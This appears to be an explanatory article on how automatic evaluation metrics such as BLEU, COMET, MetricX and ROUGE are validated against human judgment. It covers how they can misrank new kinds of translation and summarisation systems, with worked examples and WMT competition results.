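# Automatic evaluation metrics that misrank new kinds of AI model

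## How an automatic metric is validated

An automatic evaluation metric scores a system's output without a human judging it. Researchers use metrics to compare systems whose tasks have no single right answer, such as translators, summarisers, image generators and chatbots. Many metrics compare the output with a reference, a human-written answer to the same input. BLEU, introduced in 2002, became the standard metric in machine translation. It counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with its reference. Many newer metrics are neural networks, and some are large language models instructed to grade the output.

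People trust a metric because its scores once agreed with human judgment on some set of systems. That agreement can fail for a different kind of system, and the metric may then rank the new system too low or too high. Researchers have looked for such failures in translation, summarisation, image generation and language modelling, with mixed results. The same worry applies to alignment evaluations, which are meant to measure whether a model behaves as intended, for instance honestly or safely.

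### The cost of human judgment

Automatic metrics exist because human evaluation is slow and expensive. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) timed professional translators who marked the errors in English–Japanese translations and scored each translation from 0 to 100. The translators took 77.8 seconds per paragraph-length segment when they saw one translation at a time, and 53.7 seconds when they saw three side by side. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly competition with human judging, and *In the Blind* (2026) reports 102,060 annotation items over 48 systems in the 2026 round. At 53.7 seconds per item, the judging would take about 1,500 hours.

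The results also come late. According to the task page for WMT26 (2026), teams had until 2 August to submit their metrics' scores, but the human judgments would not be complete until around September. A developer choosing between twenty versions of a model this week cannot wait that long. Even expensive metrics are cheaper than expert annotation. The strongest evaluator in *Beyond Prompts* (2026), which runs on a large language model, costs roughly a twentieth as much.

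Human scores are noisy, too. In the main experiment by Zouhar and colleagues, two annotators who scored the same translation differed by 17 to 20 points on average. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), by Tencent's Hunyuan team, ten professional annotators scored 651 translations, and the ten scores for a translation had a standard deviation of 15.6 points on average. If annotators err independently, averaging over 500 outputs reduces this noise to about 0.7 points, which is why a trustworthy human score for a system requires hundreds of judgments.

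### Measuring agreement

Researchers validate a metric by comparing its scores with human judgments, a process called meta-evaluation. They run several systems on the same inputs, pay people to score the outputs, apply the metric to those outputs, and compute how well the two sets of scores agree. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes a large study of this kind, with around 20 translation systems for each of 16 language pairs. For 14 of the pairs, annotators marked the faulty passages and then gave a score from 0 to 100 on a slider. For the other two, they also classified each error, and a formula deducted one point for a minor error and five for a major one. The organisers then compared the scores from 48 automatic raters with the human scores.

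A metric's scores can be compared with human scores at two levels. At system level, the researcher averages the scores of all of a system's outputs, so each system is one data point. At output level, which translation researchers call segment level, each output is a data point. A metric can do well on the averages and badly on single outputs. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (Wei, 2019) notes that BLEU's system-level correlation with human scores exceeded 0.9 for translation into English, while its segment-level correlation stayed below 0.5. One of Wei's examples is a two-word translation that left a person's name in Chinese characters. Humans scored it very low, but it got 0.71 on BLEU's scale of 0 to 1 because the rest matched the reference. A sound paraphrase of a sentence about closing two factories got 0.07. Much of the error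 in single scores averages out over a whole test set.

The two levels can favour different metrics. *Hy-MT3* reproduces results from the 2026 WMT study in which spBLEU, a version of BLEU that counts word fragments, scores higher than the neural metric COMET22 at system level (0.885 to 0.862) but lower at segment level (0.566 to 0.610). The study used a different formula for each level, so the fall from 0.885 to 0.566 means little by itself, but the change in order matters when choosing a metric. The system level is relevant to choosing between two systems, and the segment level to catching individual bad translations.

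For a long time the usual measure of agreement was Pearson's r. Write xᵢ for the human score of system i, yᵢ for its metric score, and x̄ and ȳ for the averages over all systems. Then

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) ÷ √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² ]

Pearson's r runs from −1 to 1, and it equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) showed in *Tangled up in BLEU* that a few outlying systems can distort r, because it depends on distances as well as on order.

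Kendall's τ (tau) uses order alone. It takes every possible pair of systems and calls a pair concordant if the human and metric scores put the same system ahead, and discordant if they put different systems ahead:

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) ÷ all pairs

Wei computed both coefficients for BLEU on data from 2017. For 11 German-to-English systems, r was 0.92 and τ was 0.56. Eleven systems make 55 pairs, so a τ of 0.56 means that BLEU ranked 43 pairs correctly and 12 incorrectly. Few people would guess from an r of 0.92 alone that more than one pair in five was in the wrong order.

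Pairwise accuracy states that result directly:

accuracy = pairs that the metric and the humans put in the same order ÷ all pairs

Where there are no ties, pairwise accuracy equals (1 + τ) ÷ 2, so the German–English figure is 78%. In *To Ship or Not to Ship*, Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021) argued for this measure because people mostly use metrics to decide which of two systems is better, for example before they publish a result or deploy a new model. The measure is less reliable for near-ties, where the human ranking may be due to chance. When Kocmi and colleagues kept only the 1,717 of their 3,344 system pairs with a statistically significant difference in human scores, the best metric's accuracy rose from 83.4% to 96.5%.

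Soft pairwise accuracy has been WMT's official system-level measure since 2024, according to *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) and the later WMT results. It handles near-ties by comparing degrees of confidence. For each pair of systems, the researcher runs one significance test on the human scores and another on the metric scores. The pair scores 1 minus the gap between the two p-values, whereas plain accuracy counts it as either right or wrong.

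### Which systems go into the study

Each of these numbers depends on both the metric and the set of systems it was tested on. The choice of systems matters most when they come from different model families, which are groups of systems built or trained in broadly the same way. Phrase-based translators, which assemble a translation from stored fragments, are one family, and neural translators are another. Systems in the same family tend to make similar mistakes, so a metric that works well for one family may work badly for another.

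The size of a validation study does not make up for a narrow choice of systems. Kocmi and colleagues used 2.3 million human judgments of 4,380 systems, at the time the largest such collection they knew of, but all of the systems were neural. Their study is strong evidence about how well metrics rank neural translation systems against each other, but it offers no direct evidence about other kinds of system.

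Wei therefore recommends validating a metric on a mix of simple baselines, the best current systems, and systems that work by different approaches. For translation, Wei names transfer-based systems (which apply hand-written grammar rules), statistical systems and neural ones. This variety matters because earlier work had found that BLEU correlates poorly with human judgment when the pool includes rule-based systems, and leaving them out had made BLEU's correlations look better. Wei also suggests adding variants of one system, such as copies trained on only part of the data, and reporting agreement at both levels.

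Wei sets a minimum of five systems for system-level correlation, the fewest that can show with statistical significance that the correlation is not zero. If systems are compared by rank, a random ordering of four matches or exactly reverses the human ranking one time in twelve, which is above the usual significance threshold of one in twenty. With five systems, the chance is one in sixty. Even then, Pearson's r has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant, and five systems leave little room for a mix of families.

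The choice of systems can also determine which metric ranks highest. In *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025) divided the errors marked by humans into errors of adequacy (whether the meaning is preserved) and errors of fluency (whether the text reads naturally). In WMT's data, the variance of the systems' average scores was about three times as large for adequacy as for fluency, which favoured metrics that respond mainly to adequacy.

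To test the effect, Shayegh and colleagues regrouped the existing translations into artificial systems, without adding new translations or human judgments. One artificial system got the most adequate available translation of every segment, the next got the second most adequate, and so on. They then did the same for fluency. On WMT's original systems, CometKiwi 22 XXL ranked first of 13 metrics by pairwise accuracy, and the researchers' own version of MetricX ranked seventh. On the artificial systems, MetricX ranked third and CometKiwi seventh. The researchers acknowledge that the artificial pool is not realistic, but it shows how much a metric's rank can depend on which systems it is tested on.

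*The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) reviews how the inventors of well-known metrics first tested them. Nearly all of the inventors reported good agreement with human judgment, but their figures are not comparable because they used different tasks, datasets, correlation measures and levels of analysis.

### The family offset

A well-validated metric can misrank a system from a new family, as an invented example shows. Five systems from an old family have human quality scores of 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80, and each one's metric score is exactly half its quality. A system from a new family then appears with a quality of 85, the highest of all, but its metric score is 10 less than half its quality. Its score is therefore 32.5, the same as that of the old system with a quality of 65.

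| System | Family | Human quality | Metric score | Rank by humans | Rank by metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | old | 60 | 30 | 6 | 6 |
| B | old | 65 | 32.5 | 5 | 4 (tie) |
| C | old | 70 | 35 | 4 | 3 |
| D | old | 75 | 37.5 | 3 | 2 |
| E | old | 80 | 40 | 2 | 1 |
| F | new | 85 | 32.5 | 1 | 4 (tie) |

For the five old systems, r and τ are both 1.00, and the metric orders all ten pairs correctly. When F is included, r falls to about 0.54 and τ to 0.53. The metric orders 11 of the 15 pairs correctly, gets three wrong and ties one. It places F, the best of the six systems, in a tie for fourth with one of the weakest.

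The missing 10 points are the family offset, the amount by which a metric scores one model family too high or too low at equal quality. The metric score is ½ × quality + b, where b is the offset, 0 for the old family and −10 for the new one. When two systems come from the same family, b cancels out and the metric orders them correctly. For example, a second new-family system with a quality of 90 would score 35, correctly ahead of F. Only comparisons across families can come out in the wrong order, so a study confined to either family would report a perfect correlation and would not reveal the problem.

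The closer two systems are in quality, the smaller the offset needed to misrank them. F leads E by 5 points of quality, which corresponds to 2.5 points of metric score, so any downward offset larger than 2.5 would have put F behind E. F's offset of 10 is equivalent to 20 points of quality, so F scores the same as B. New families are often only modestly better than the best of the old ones, and a modest offset is then enough to hide their lead.

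A large pool of old systems can hide the offset in the overall correlation. If the study had contained four systems at each of the five old quality levels, plus F, the correlation would be 0.83, which many researchers would accept. Yet the metric would place F, the best of the 21 systems, in a tie for thirteenth. This is a particular danger in a paradigm shift, which is the arrival of a model family whose outputs or workings differ in kind from those in the validation study. At first, there may be only one or two such systems to include.

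Running the metric on more outputs does not help either. Averaging removes random error but not the offset, which is the same in every output or at least tends in the same direction. More generally, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) state in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that a comparison based only on metric scores has a very small variance, because outputs are plentiful, but remains biased. In the example, the metric's difference between F and E converges to −7.5 as outputs are added, while the true difference in quality is +5.

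Their remedy is to collect human scores for a small share of the outputs and use them to correct the metric:

estimated difference = λ × (average metric difference on outputs without human scores) + average of (human difference − λ × metric difference) on outputs with human scores

Here λ (lambda) is a weight the researcher chooses. For F and E the formula gives −7.5λ + (5 + 7.5λ), which is 5 for any λ, so the offset cancels. The fraction of human annotation saved is roughly the square of the correlation, across outputs, between the human and metric differences, so a correlation of 0.5 saves about a quarter. The correction still needs people to judge some of the new system's own outputs, because human scores for older systems cannot replace these judgments.

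## Machine translation: BLEU and the learned metrics that followed it

Machine translation has the longest record of how automatic metrics perform on new kinds of system. Since BLEU appeared, developers have moved from phrase-based systems to neural ones, and then to large language models. Public competitions collected human scores throughout, so researchers could check the automatic rankings against them after each change.

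### How BLEU works

The word sequences that BLEU counts are called n-grams, where n is the number of words. For each n from 1 to 4 it computes a precision pₙ, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in a reference:

pₙ = matched n-grams ÷ all n-grams in the output

Both counts cover the whole test set. A repeated n-gram earns credit only as many times as it occurs in a single reference, so a system gains nothing by repeating a common word.

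Precision alone would favour very short outputs, because a system could simply leave out the difficult words. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty, BP. Write c for the length of the output and r for the length of the references, using for each sentence the reference closest in length. Then

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise

BLEU = BP × exp[¼ × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ln p₃ + ln p₄)]

The second factor is the geometric mean of the four precisions. Many papers multiply the score by 100.

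This example comes from Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn's *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006). An Arabic–English system produced a sentence that starts "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane" and ends, ungrammatically, "which will to Miami, Florida". With punctuation marks counted as words, the sentence has 18 words, 17 pairs, 16 triples and 15 runs of four. Of these, 15 words, 10 pairs, 5 triples and 3 runs of four match at least one of four references, so the precisions are 0.83, 0.59, 0.31 and 0.20. Their product is 0.0306, and its fourth root is 0.42. The nearest reference also has 18 words, so BP is e⁰ = 1 and the BLEU score is 0.42. If the output had been 15 words long, BP would have cut its score by 18%.

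BLEU ignores where in the sentence the matching pieces appear. The example has 10 matching pairs of adjacent words among its 18 words, so it divides into 8 blocks that can be reordered without losing a match. That gives 8! = 40,320 orderings with at least the same score, including one that starts "which will he was, when taken". The words "when" and "taken" match nothing in the references, so replacing them with "black" and "helicopters" would not change the score. For some longer sentences in the same evaluation, Callison-Burch and colleagues counted more than 10⁷³ such orderings.

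The closer a translation is to one of the references, the fewer ways there are to reorder its words without changing its BLEU score. BLEU is therefore least precise for translations that are far from all the references. These include both bad translations and good ones that are worded differently, and BLEU gives both low scores.

### Two counterexamples from 2006

The first counterexample in the 2006 paper came from the 2005 evaluation run by NIST, the US standards institute. Two judges rated each sentence from 1 to 5 for adequacy and for fluency. Of the seven Arabic–English entries, the one the judges ranked first came sixth by BLEU. The squared Pearson correlation (R²) between BLEU and adequacy was 0.14 with this entry included and 0.87 without it. For fluency, removing the entry raised R² from 0.002 to 0.74.

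In one example, the reference translation had an Iranian minister who "would boycott the conference". The entry that humans ranked first had "will not attend the conference", and judges gave this translation 4s and 5s. The entry that BLEU ranked second garbled the sentence and lost the boycott, and judges gave it 2s and 3s. Yet the garbled version matched more single words (27 to 24) and two-word sequences (20 to 19), the same number of three-word sequences, and only slightly fewer four-word sequences (10 to 12).

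The outlier was produced with human help, not by a new architecture. English speakers who knew no Arabic had chosen among machine translations of each phrase and then edited the result. Callison-Burch had written the system description for that entry. The other six were phrase-based systems trained on the same parallel text. The NIST data therefore show BLEU failing when human-edited translations are compared with fully automatic ones, which is related to failing across model families but not the same thing.

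In a second experiment, which is closer to a real test, Callison-Burch and colleagues compared Systran, a commercial translator that used hand-written rules, with two phrase-based systems they had built. They trained one on the full French–English proceedings of the European Parliament, 14 to 15 million words in each language. They trained the other on a sixty-fourth of that text, a fraction they picked to put its BLEU score slightly above Systran's. Three judges then rated 300 sentences from each system for fluency and adequacy, and rated Systran far higher than its BLEU score would suggest.

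Matching the weak statistical system to Systran on BLEU was a good design choice because, when two systems have nearly equal metric scores, any large gap in their human ratings is a direct estimate of how much the metric favors one family of systems over the other. However, the test sentences came from the same parliamentary proceedings as the training data, so the statistical systems had learned the style of the references, while Systran was a general-purpose product. Part of Systran's low BLEU score may be due to unfamiliar subject matter rather than its translation rules.

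### Why BLEU favoured statistical systems

The way phrase-based systems build sentences probably raised their BLEU scores, though it was not the only cause. These systems combine fragments of human translations, and they choose among candidates partly with a language model that assigns probabilities to short word sequences. Their output therefore contains many word sequences that human translators often use, and BLEU counts the sequences that also appear in human reference translations. A rule-based system takes its wording from a dictionary and a grammar, so it may choose a correct word that none of the references contains. One such word can prevent up to four four-word matches.

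The other feature is tuning. A phrase-based system scores each candidate translation e with a weighted sum,

score(e) = λ₁h₁(e) + λ₂h₂(e) + … + λₖhₖ(e)

where the h's are quantities such as the probability of each phrase pair, and the λ's are weights. In minimum error rate training, the standard method at the time, developers searched for the weights that gave the highest BLEU score on a development set. Most of the six automatic NIST entries had gone through it, and so had the larger of the two statistical systems in the Systran experiment. Developers could not tune a set of hand-written rules in this way.

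Matching fragments would produce a family offset even if nobody had tried to raise BLEU, whereas tuning to BLEU is a mild form of over-optimisation. The 2006 experiments cannot separate the two effects. That would require comparing tuned and untuned copies of the same phrase-based system with Systran.

Callison-Burch and colleagues still considered BLEU suitable for tracking broad, incremental changes to one system, for comparing systems that work in similar ways, and for tuning parameters until a better metric was available. They considered it unsuitable for comparing systems with radically different strategies, for detecting improvements in aspects of translation that it models badly, and for monitoring improvements that seldom occur in the test text. They expected the other overlap metrics of the time to share this weakness to varying degrees.

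Some researchers had added syntax or word-sense disambiguation to their translation systems and seen no gain in BLEU. The paper also suggested that this work might be worth re-evaluating with human judges. If a metric scores a new approach too low, researchers may abandon the approach before anyone collects the human judgments that would expose the error.

### The switch to neural translation

In the mid-2010s, neural systems replaced phrase-based ones. A neural system generates a translation one word or word piece at a time from a numerical representation of the source sentence, instead of joining stored fragments. Developers usually trained these systems to predict human translations rather than to maximise BLEU. Neural systems therefore lacked both of the likely advantages that phrase-based systems had in BLEU scoring, so one would expect BLEU to undervalue them.

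Wei sorted the Chinese–English systems in WMT's 2017 competition by type and found that BLEU correlated better with human scores among the neural systems than among the statistical ones. Wei suggests that the switch from statistical to neural systems helps explain why reported correlations between BLEU and human judgment had been rising over the years. The comparison included only five statistical systems, four of them anonymised online services.

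More importantly, correlations within each type cannot show whether BLEU undervalues one type relative to the other. For all 16 Chinese–English systems together, τ was 0.77, which means that BLEU ordered 106 of the 120 pairs correctly and misordered 14. If the eleven remaining systems were all neural, 55 of the pairs compared a neural system with a statistical one, and BLEU ordered most of those correctly, since it misordered at most 14. But if the neural systems were much better than the statistical ones, BLEU could have missed a good part of their lead and still ranked them ahead.

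Another 2017 task also supports the advice to compare similar systems with each other. Every participant trained the same neural model for English–Czech translation, but with different settings. BLEU scores followed human scores more closely there than in the main English–Czech competition, which included a mixture of systems. According to Wei, this is because systems with the same architecture make similar mistakes, so human judges mark them down by similar amounts.

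Wei also divided the Chinese–English translations into thirds by human score. The BLEU scores of the bad and the average translations overlapped heavily, and only the good third stood out. BLEU mostly detected translations that nearly repeated the reference. This is enough to rank systems as long as the better ones produce such translations more often. BLEU becomes less reliable once many systems produce good translations that are worded differently from the reference.

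### Metrics trained on human ratings

Learned metrics are supposed to solve the problem of paraphrase. COMET, introduced in 2020, uses a neural network trained on text in about a hundred languages. The network turns the source, the translation and the reference into three lists of numbers, s, t and r. A smaller network predicts a quality score from t, r, the differences |t − s| and |t − r|, and the element-by-element products t × s and t × r. COMET's developers trained it to minimise the average squared difference between its scores and those people had given. Two sentences with the same meaning get similar lists of numbers even if they share few words, so "will not attend" can earn credit for "would boycott".

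Several later metrics build on COMET, including CometKiwi, which needs only the source and the translation, not a reference, and xCOMET, which also marks the passages it classes as errors. Google's MetricX predicts an error score from 0 to 25, where lower is better. For the 2025 version, described in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3, an openly available language model, on public WMT data.

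The choice of systems affects a learned metric itself as well as its validation study, because the metric has learned what good and bad translations look like from the output of earlier years' systems. It has had little chance to learn the kinds of error that those systems seldom made.

Reference-free metrics can give very high scores to fluent, faithful translations in the wrong language, because they typically receive no label for the target language. *In the Blind* used MetricX and CometKiwi together to select the best candidates from seven models' translations of 3,277 documents. In 145 cases, the selected translation was in the wrong language. Most of these were fluent Russian or Ukrainian in place of Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian. For Belarusian, 63 of the 198 selected translations were in the wrong language.

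The metrics do penalise some related errors. In a controlled test, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*) used CometKiwi to score untranslated source text as if it were a translation. The text scored 0.23 on average, compared with 0.55 for human references. When only the first quarter of the text was untranslated, the score was 0.46. The score therefore falls roughly in proportion to the amount of untranslated text, but it may not fall at all for a complete translation into a neighbouring language.

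By 2024 large language models had become serious translators, and that year's WMT metrics task focused on whether metrics built on older systems could still assess their output. Annotators marked and classified the errors in translations for three language pairs, and the organisers compared the results with the metrics' scores. Metrics fine-tuned on human ratings performed well, as they had the year before, despite the change of model family. However, a metric that performs well on average can still consistently score one or two systems too high or too low.

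### WMT25: first by the metrics, lower with human judges

Most teams in the 2025 competition built their systems on large language models. The organisers could not afford to have people judge every entry, so they first ranked the systems with a combined score called AutoRank. For most language pairs it had five components. MetricX and xCOMET are trained metrics that use a reference, CometKiwi is a trained metric that does not, and the last two were language models (GPT-4.1 and Command A) that graded translations under a prompt called GEMBA. To put the five on one scale, Kocmi and colleagues computed for each metric

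z = (system's score − median score) ÷ (best score − 25th-percentile score)

Each system's z was averaged over the metrics, and the averages were rescaled so that the best system got 1 and the worst got N, the number of systems. Using the 25th percentile instead of the lowest score keeps one very bad system from pushing the others' scores close together.

The organisers knew that this ranking could mislead. In August 2025, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* carried a warning that it might favour systems that re-rank their own output. In quality-estimation re-ranking, a system generates many candidate translations and keeps the one with the best score from a reference-free metric. In minimum Bayes risk decoding, it keeps the candidate that is most similar on average to all the others, with similarity measured by a metric m:

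chosen translation = the candidate y that maximises the average of m(y, y′) over all candidates y′

Either way, the metric has already picked the output that a related metric will later score.

AutoRank placed Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT first for 15 of the 16 language pairs with human evaluation. Human judges placed it level with the best system for only two of those pairs, English–Italian and English–Korean. They preferred Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro overall, placing it in the top group for 14 pairs. The table compares the two systems on some of the pairs that annotators scored from 0 to 100.

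| Language pair | AutoRank, Shy-hunyuan-MT | AutoRank, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Human score, Shy-hunyuan-MT | Human score, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Chinese | 1.0 | 4.0 | 88.2 | 83.8 |
| English–Italian | 1.0 | 4.4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| English–Russian | 1.0 | 4.4 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| English–Japanese | 1.0 | 2.5 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| English–Estonian | 1.0 | 2.5 | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| English–Icelandic | 1.0 | 1.8 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
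| English–Egyptian Arabic | 1.0 | 5.8 | 3.2 | 60.6 |

AutoRank and the human scores agreed on which of these two systems was better for only three of the 16 pairs: Chinese, Korean and Bhojpuri.

Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the way Tencent trained the system may be the cause. Tencent used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several translations of a text, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the better-rated ones more likely. The ratings came from xCOMET and from GEMBA run on the DeepSeek V3 model. A smaller version of xCOMET and two other runs of GEMBA were three of AutoRank's five components. The organisers saw similar drops for other systems, at least some of which had also used metrics in training or re-ranking.

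This is probably most of the explanation, but it cannot be all of it. For Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, the organisers did not trust the neural metrics and ranked systems only by chrF++, which counts shared character sequences and words. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first there too, while human judges put it sixth, yet chrF++ was not among the training signals that the organisers name. All the Maasai translations were close to unusable, so their order does not matter much.

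The gap for Egyptian Arabic seems to have a different cause. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of the Egyptian variety, and metrics without a language label would probably miss this. Three other systems with AutoRank scores between 2.5 and 3.5 also got less than 4 points out of 100 from the judges, while GPT-4.1, with a much worse AutoRank of 6.7, got 77. This gap, the largest in the table, probably reflects a weakness that affected many systems, whether or not they were trained on metrics.

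Shy-hunyuan-MT was still a good system. It came second in translation from English into Chinese, Russian and Czech, and among systems with open weights and no more than 20 billion parameters, it was the best in ten language pairs. Training against metrics may well have both improved its translations and raised its scores by more than the improvement justified. Comparing it with a copy trained without the metric rewards would show how much of the gain was real, but the competition didn't include one.

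AutoRank also decided which systems people would judge. The organisers took the eight best systems in the restricted class, then added others by AutoRank until each language pair had about 18. Around 15 to 25 systems per pair got no human scores. Human judges could correct the position of an overrated system, as they did with Shy-hunyuan-MT, but an underrated system could be left out, and its automatic rank then became its official result. The 2025 results are therefore much better evidence about metrics overrating systems than about metrics underrating them.

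The same selection complicates later use of the data. *In the Blind* compares three reference-free metrics with the 2025 human scores for 37 systems in seven language pairs. Average τ was 0.29 for MetricX, 0.17 for CometKiwi and 0.12 for xCOMET, which means they put roughly 65%, 59% and 56% of system pairs in the right order. These results are poor, but AutoRank had already removed most of the systems with low metric scores, and any metric looks worse when the remaining systems are closer in quality.

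### WMT26: human evaluation for every system

The following year, WMT (2026) announced that people would judge every team's main entry, apart from obviously broken ones, with no preliminary ranking by automatic metrics. This removes the filter that could have kept underrated systems from human judges. The organisers planned to keep the cost manageable with a sampling method that adjusts as scores come in. Many language pairs no longer had a human reference, which made reference-free metrics more important.

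The older learned metrics did poorly in the official system-level results that *Hy-MT3* reproduces. COMET22 ranked current systems less accurately than chrF and spBLEU, which are string-matching metrics of the kind it was meant to replace. chrF, which counts shared character sequences, had a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.89, compared with 0.82 for xCOMET, 0.72 for CometKiwi and 0.92 for the best language-model judges. CometKiwi was also at a disadvantage because it worked without a reference. One possible reason for the learned metrics' poor results is that developers now train and re-rank against them but have little reason to do so against chrF. Another is that learned metrics are good at telling good translations from broken ones but bad at telling good ones apart. The published figures are not enough to decide between these explanations.

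String matching also did well in a test with artificial references. *In the Blind* assembled one reference per document from its pool of machine translations and scored the competing systems against it with chrF. For 30 systems on the 1,363 segments that also had a human translation, this ranking agreed with the human ranking at τ = 0.83, against 0.82 for chrF with the human translation as reference. The exception was GPT-5.5, which had written 23% of the artificial references. It got the highest chrF score of any system over the whole test, but human judges placed it eighth. Overlap metrics still favour output that resembles the reference, as they did in 2006, but the resemblance now arises because one model wrote some of the references.

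The same team's results for MetricX are more troubling. After adding a penalty for output in the wrong language, they used MetricX to choose among the seven models' candidate translations and entered the chosen ones in the competition, where people scored them. The table gives each model's average MetricX score across all its candidates and its average human score across only the chosen ones.

| Model | MetricX error score (lower is better) | Human score (0–100) |
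|---|---|---|
| TranslateGemma | 4.63 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.06 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.11 | 80.9 |
| HY-MT1.5 | 5.40 | 52.8 |
| Tower-Plus | 9.51 | 63.9 |
| Aya Expanse | 12.53 | 67.1 |
| EuroLLM | 13.03 | 62.6 |

MetricX rated TranslateGemma, a specialised translation model from Google, the best of the seven models, but people rated it next to last. Across all seven, there was almost no correlation between the MetricX and human rankings (rank correlation 0.07).

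The columns are not strictly comparable, because human scores exist only where the selection procedure had picked a model's candidate. Those are the cases in which MetricX rated that model most favourably, and such favourable scores are more likely than others to be wrong. The team could rule out that the specialised models had received harder documents. Gemini's competition entry scored 82.8 on the segments where the procedure had kept a GPT or Gemini candidate and 82.5 on the rest, so the two groups were about equally hard. Yet the team's translations were within about 2 points of the six strongest systems on the GPT and Gemini segments and 14 to 17 points behind them on the rest.

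A difference that large is hard to explain by unlucky selection alone, and it resembles a family offset in favour of TranslateGemma and HY-MT1.5. It may also reflect over-optimisation, since *In the Blind* notes that developers may have tuned the candidate systems on the same metrics later used to choose among them. Measuring the offset properly would require human scores for a random sample of each model's output.

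*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a language-model judge that ranked two kinds of human translation very differently. Translations that people made by correcting machine output received an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry in the competition, while those that people wrote from scratch received an average rank of 13.3. The judge's developers suggested that either the translations from scratch were less polished or the judge penalised translators who departed from the structure of the source. They left the question to the human evaluation.

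The *In the Blind* team calculated that translation from scratch came first in that evaluation. The corrected translations came eighth when all segments were weighted equally and second when all documents were. The exact places are uncertain because annotators scored different entries on partly different texts, but the result clearly favours the second reading. It also resembles the 2005 NIST case, in which the judges ranked the entry with the most human involvement first and the metric ranked it sixth.

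Developers are turning to language-model judges, whose biases need separate treatment. Cohere's *North Small Translate* (2026) states that xCOMET and MetricX no longer track human scores well, and the company evaluates its translator with GPT-5.6 Sol instead. Other developers use such judges inside the translator. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates a pool of candidates for each passage, has language models compare them in pairs, and submits the one with the most votes. Human judges scored this system among the strongest in the competition, so selecting output with an automatic judge does not always turn out as it did for Shy-hunyuan-MT. But ranking systems with a similar judge would now have the same weakness that AutoRank had in 2025.

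## Summarisation: ROUGE and the first prompted language models

Comparing a summary with one reference is riskier than comparing a translation with one. Two good translations of a sentence have the same meaning, but the writers of two good summaries can disagree about which facts matter as well as how to word them. Researchers have nevertheless compared summaries with single references for about twenty years, mostly using a metric called ROUGE. In 2022, people preferred the summaries of GPT-3, a general-purpose language model, to those of a specialised summariser that scored much higher on ROUGE.

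### How ROUGE works

Chin-Yew Lin introduced the metric in *ROUGE* (2004). The name stands for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation, and it covers several measures of overlap between a summary and a human-written one. ROUGE-1 counts shared words and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For each measure, precision is the matched share of the system's output, as in BLEU. ROUGE adds recall and combines the two in an F1 score:

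recall = matched units ÷ units in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

ROUGE-L matches the words in the longest common subsequence. Recall measures how much of the reference the summary covers, but a system can raise it just by writing longer summaries, so papers usually report F1.

Suppose the reference is "The storm cut power to thousands of homes on Monday", and one system writes "On Monday, thousands of households lost electricity in the storm". Both sentences have ten words, so precision, recall and F1 are equal. Six words match (on, Monday, thousands, of, the, storm), which gives a ROUGE-1 of 0.60. Three of the nine adjacent word pairs match, which gives a ROUGE-2 of 0.33. The matching phrases come in the opposite order, so the longest common subsequence has only two words and ROUGE-L is 0.20.

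A second system writes "The storm cut power to hundreds of homes on Sunday", which gets both the number and the day wrong.

| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful paraphrase | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Near-copy with two errors | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

The inaccurate summary scores higher on all three measures. The same bias produces a family offset when one family of systems paraphrases and another has learned to write like the references.

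### GPT-3 against fine-tuned summarisers

Until 2022, the best summarisers were fine-tuned models, which are pretrained language models trained further, in this case on hundreds of thousands of news articles paired with summaries. Most of this work used two datasets, CNN/DailyMail and XSum. In CNN/DailyMail, the reference summary is the list of highlights that the news site published with the article. In XSum, it is a single sentence from the BBC. A prompted model such as GPT-3 needs no such training, only an instruction to summarise the text.

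In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) compared the two approaches using text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3; BRIO, a fine-tuned model; and T0, which was trained on many language tasks at once. They collected 100 recent articles each from CNN and the BBC, and three annotators per article chose among the three systems' summaries. The ROUGE scores come from the standard test sets.

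| | CNN | BBC |
|---|---|---|
| Articles for which GPT-3's summary was chosen as best | 58% | 57% |
| ROUGE-L, GPT-3 | 24.7 | 20.6 |
| ROUGE-L, BRIO | 31.4 | 41.0 |

If people had no preference, each system would win about a third of the articles. With 100 articles the sampling error is about 5 percentage points, so GPT-3's lead is not due to chance. But all three annotators chose the same summary for fewer than 30% of the articles, compared with the 11% expected if each had picked one of the three summaries at random. The votes are therefore good evidence of which system people prefer on average, but weak evidence of which summary of a given article is best.

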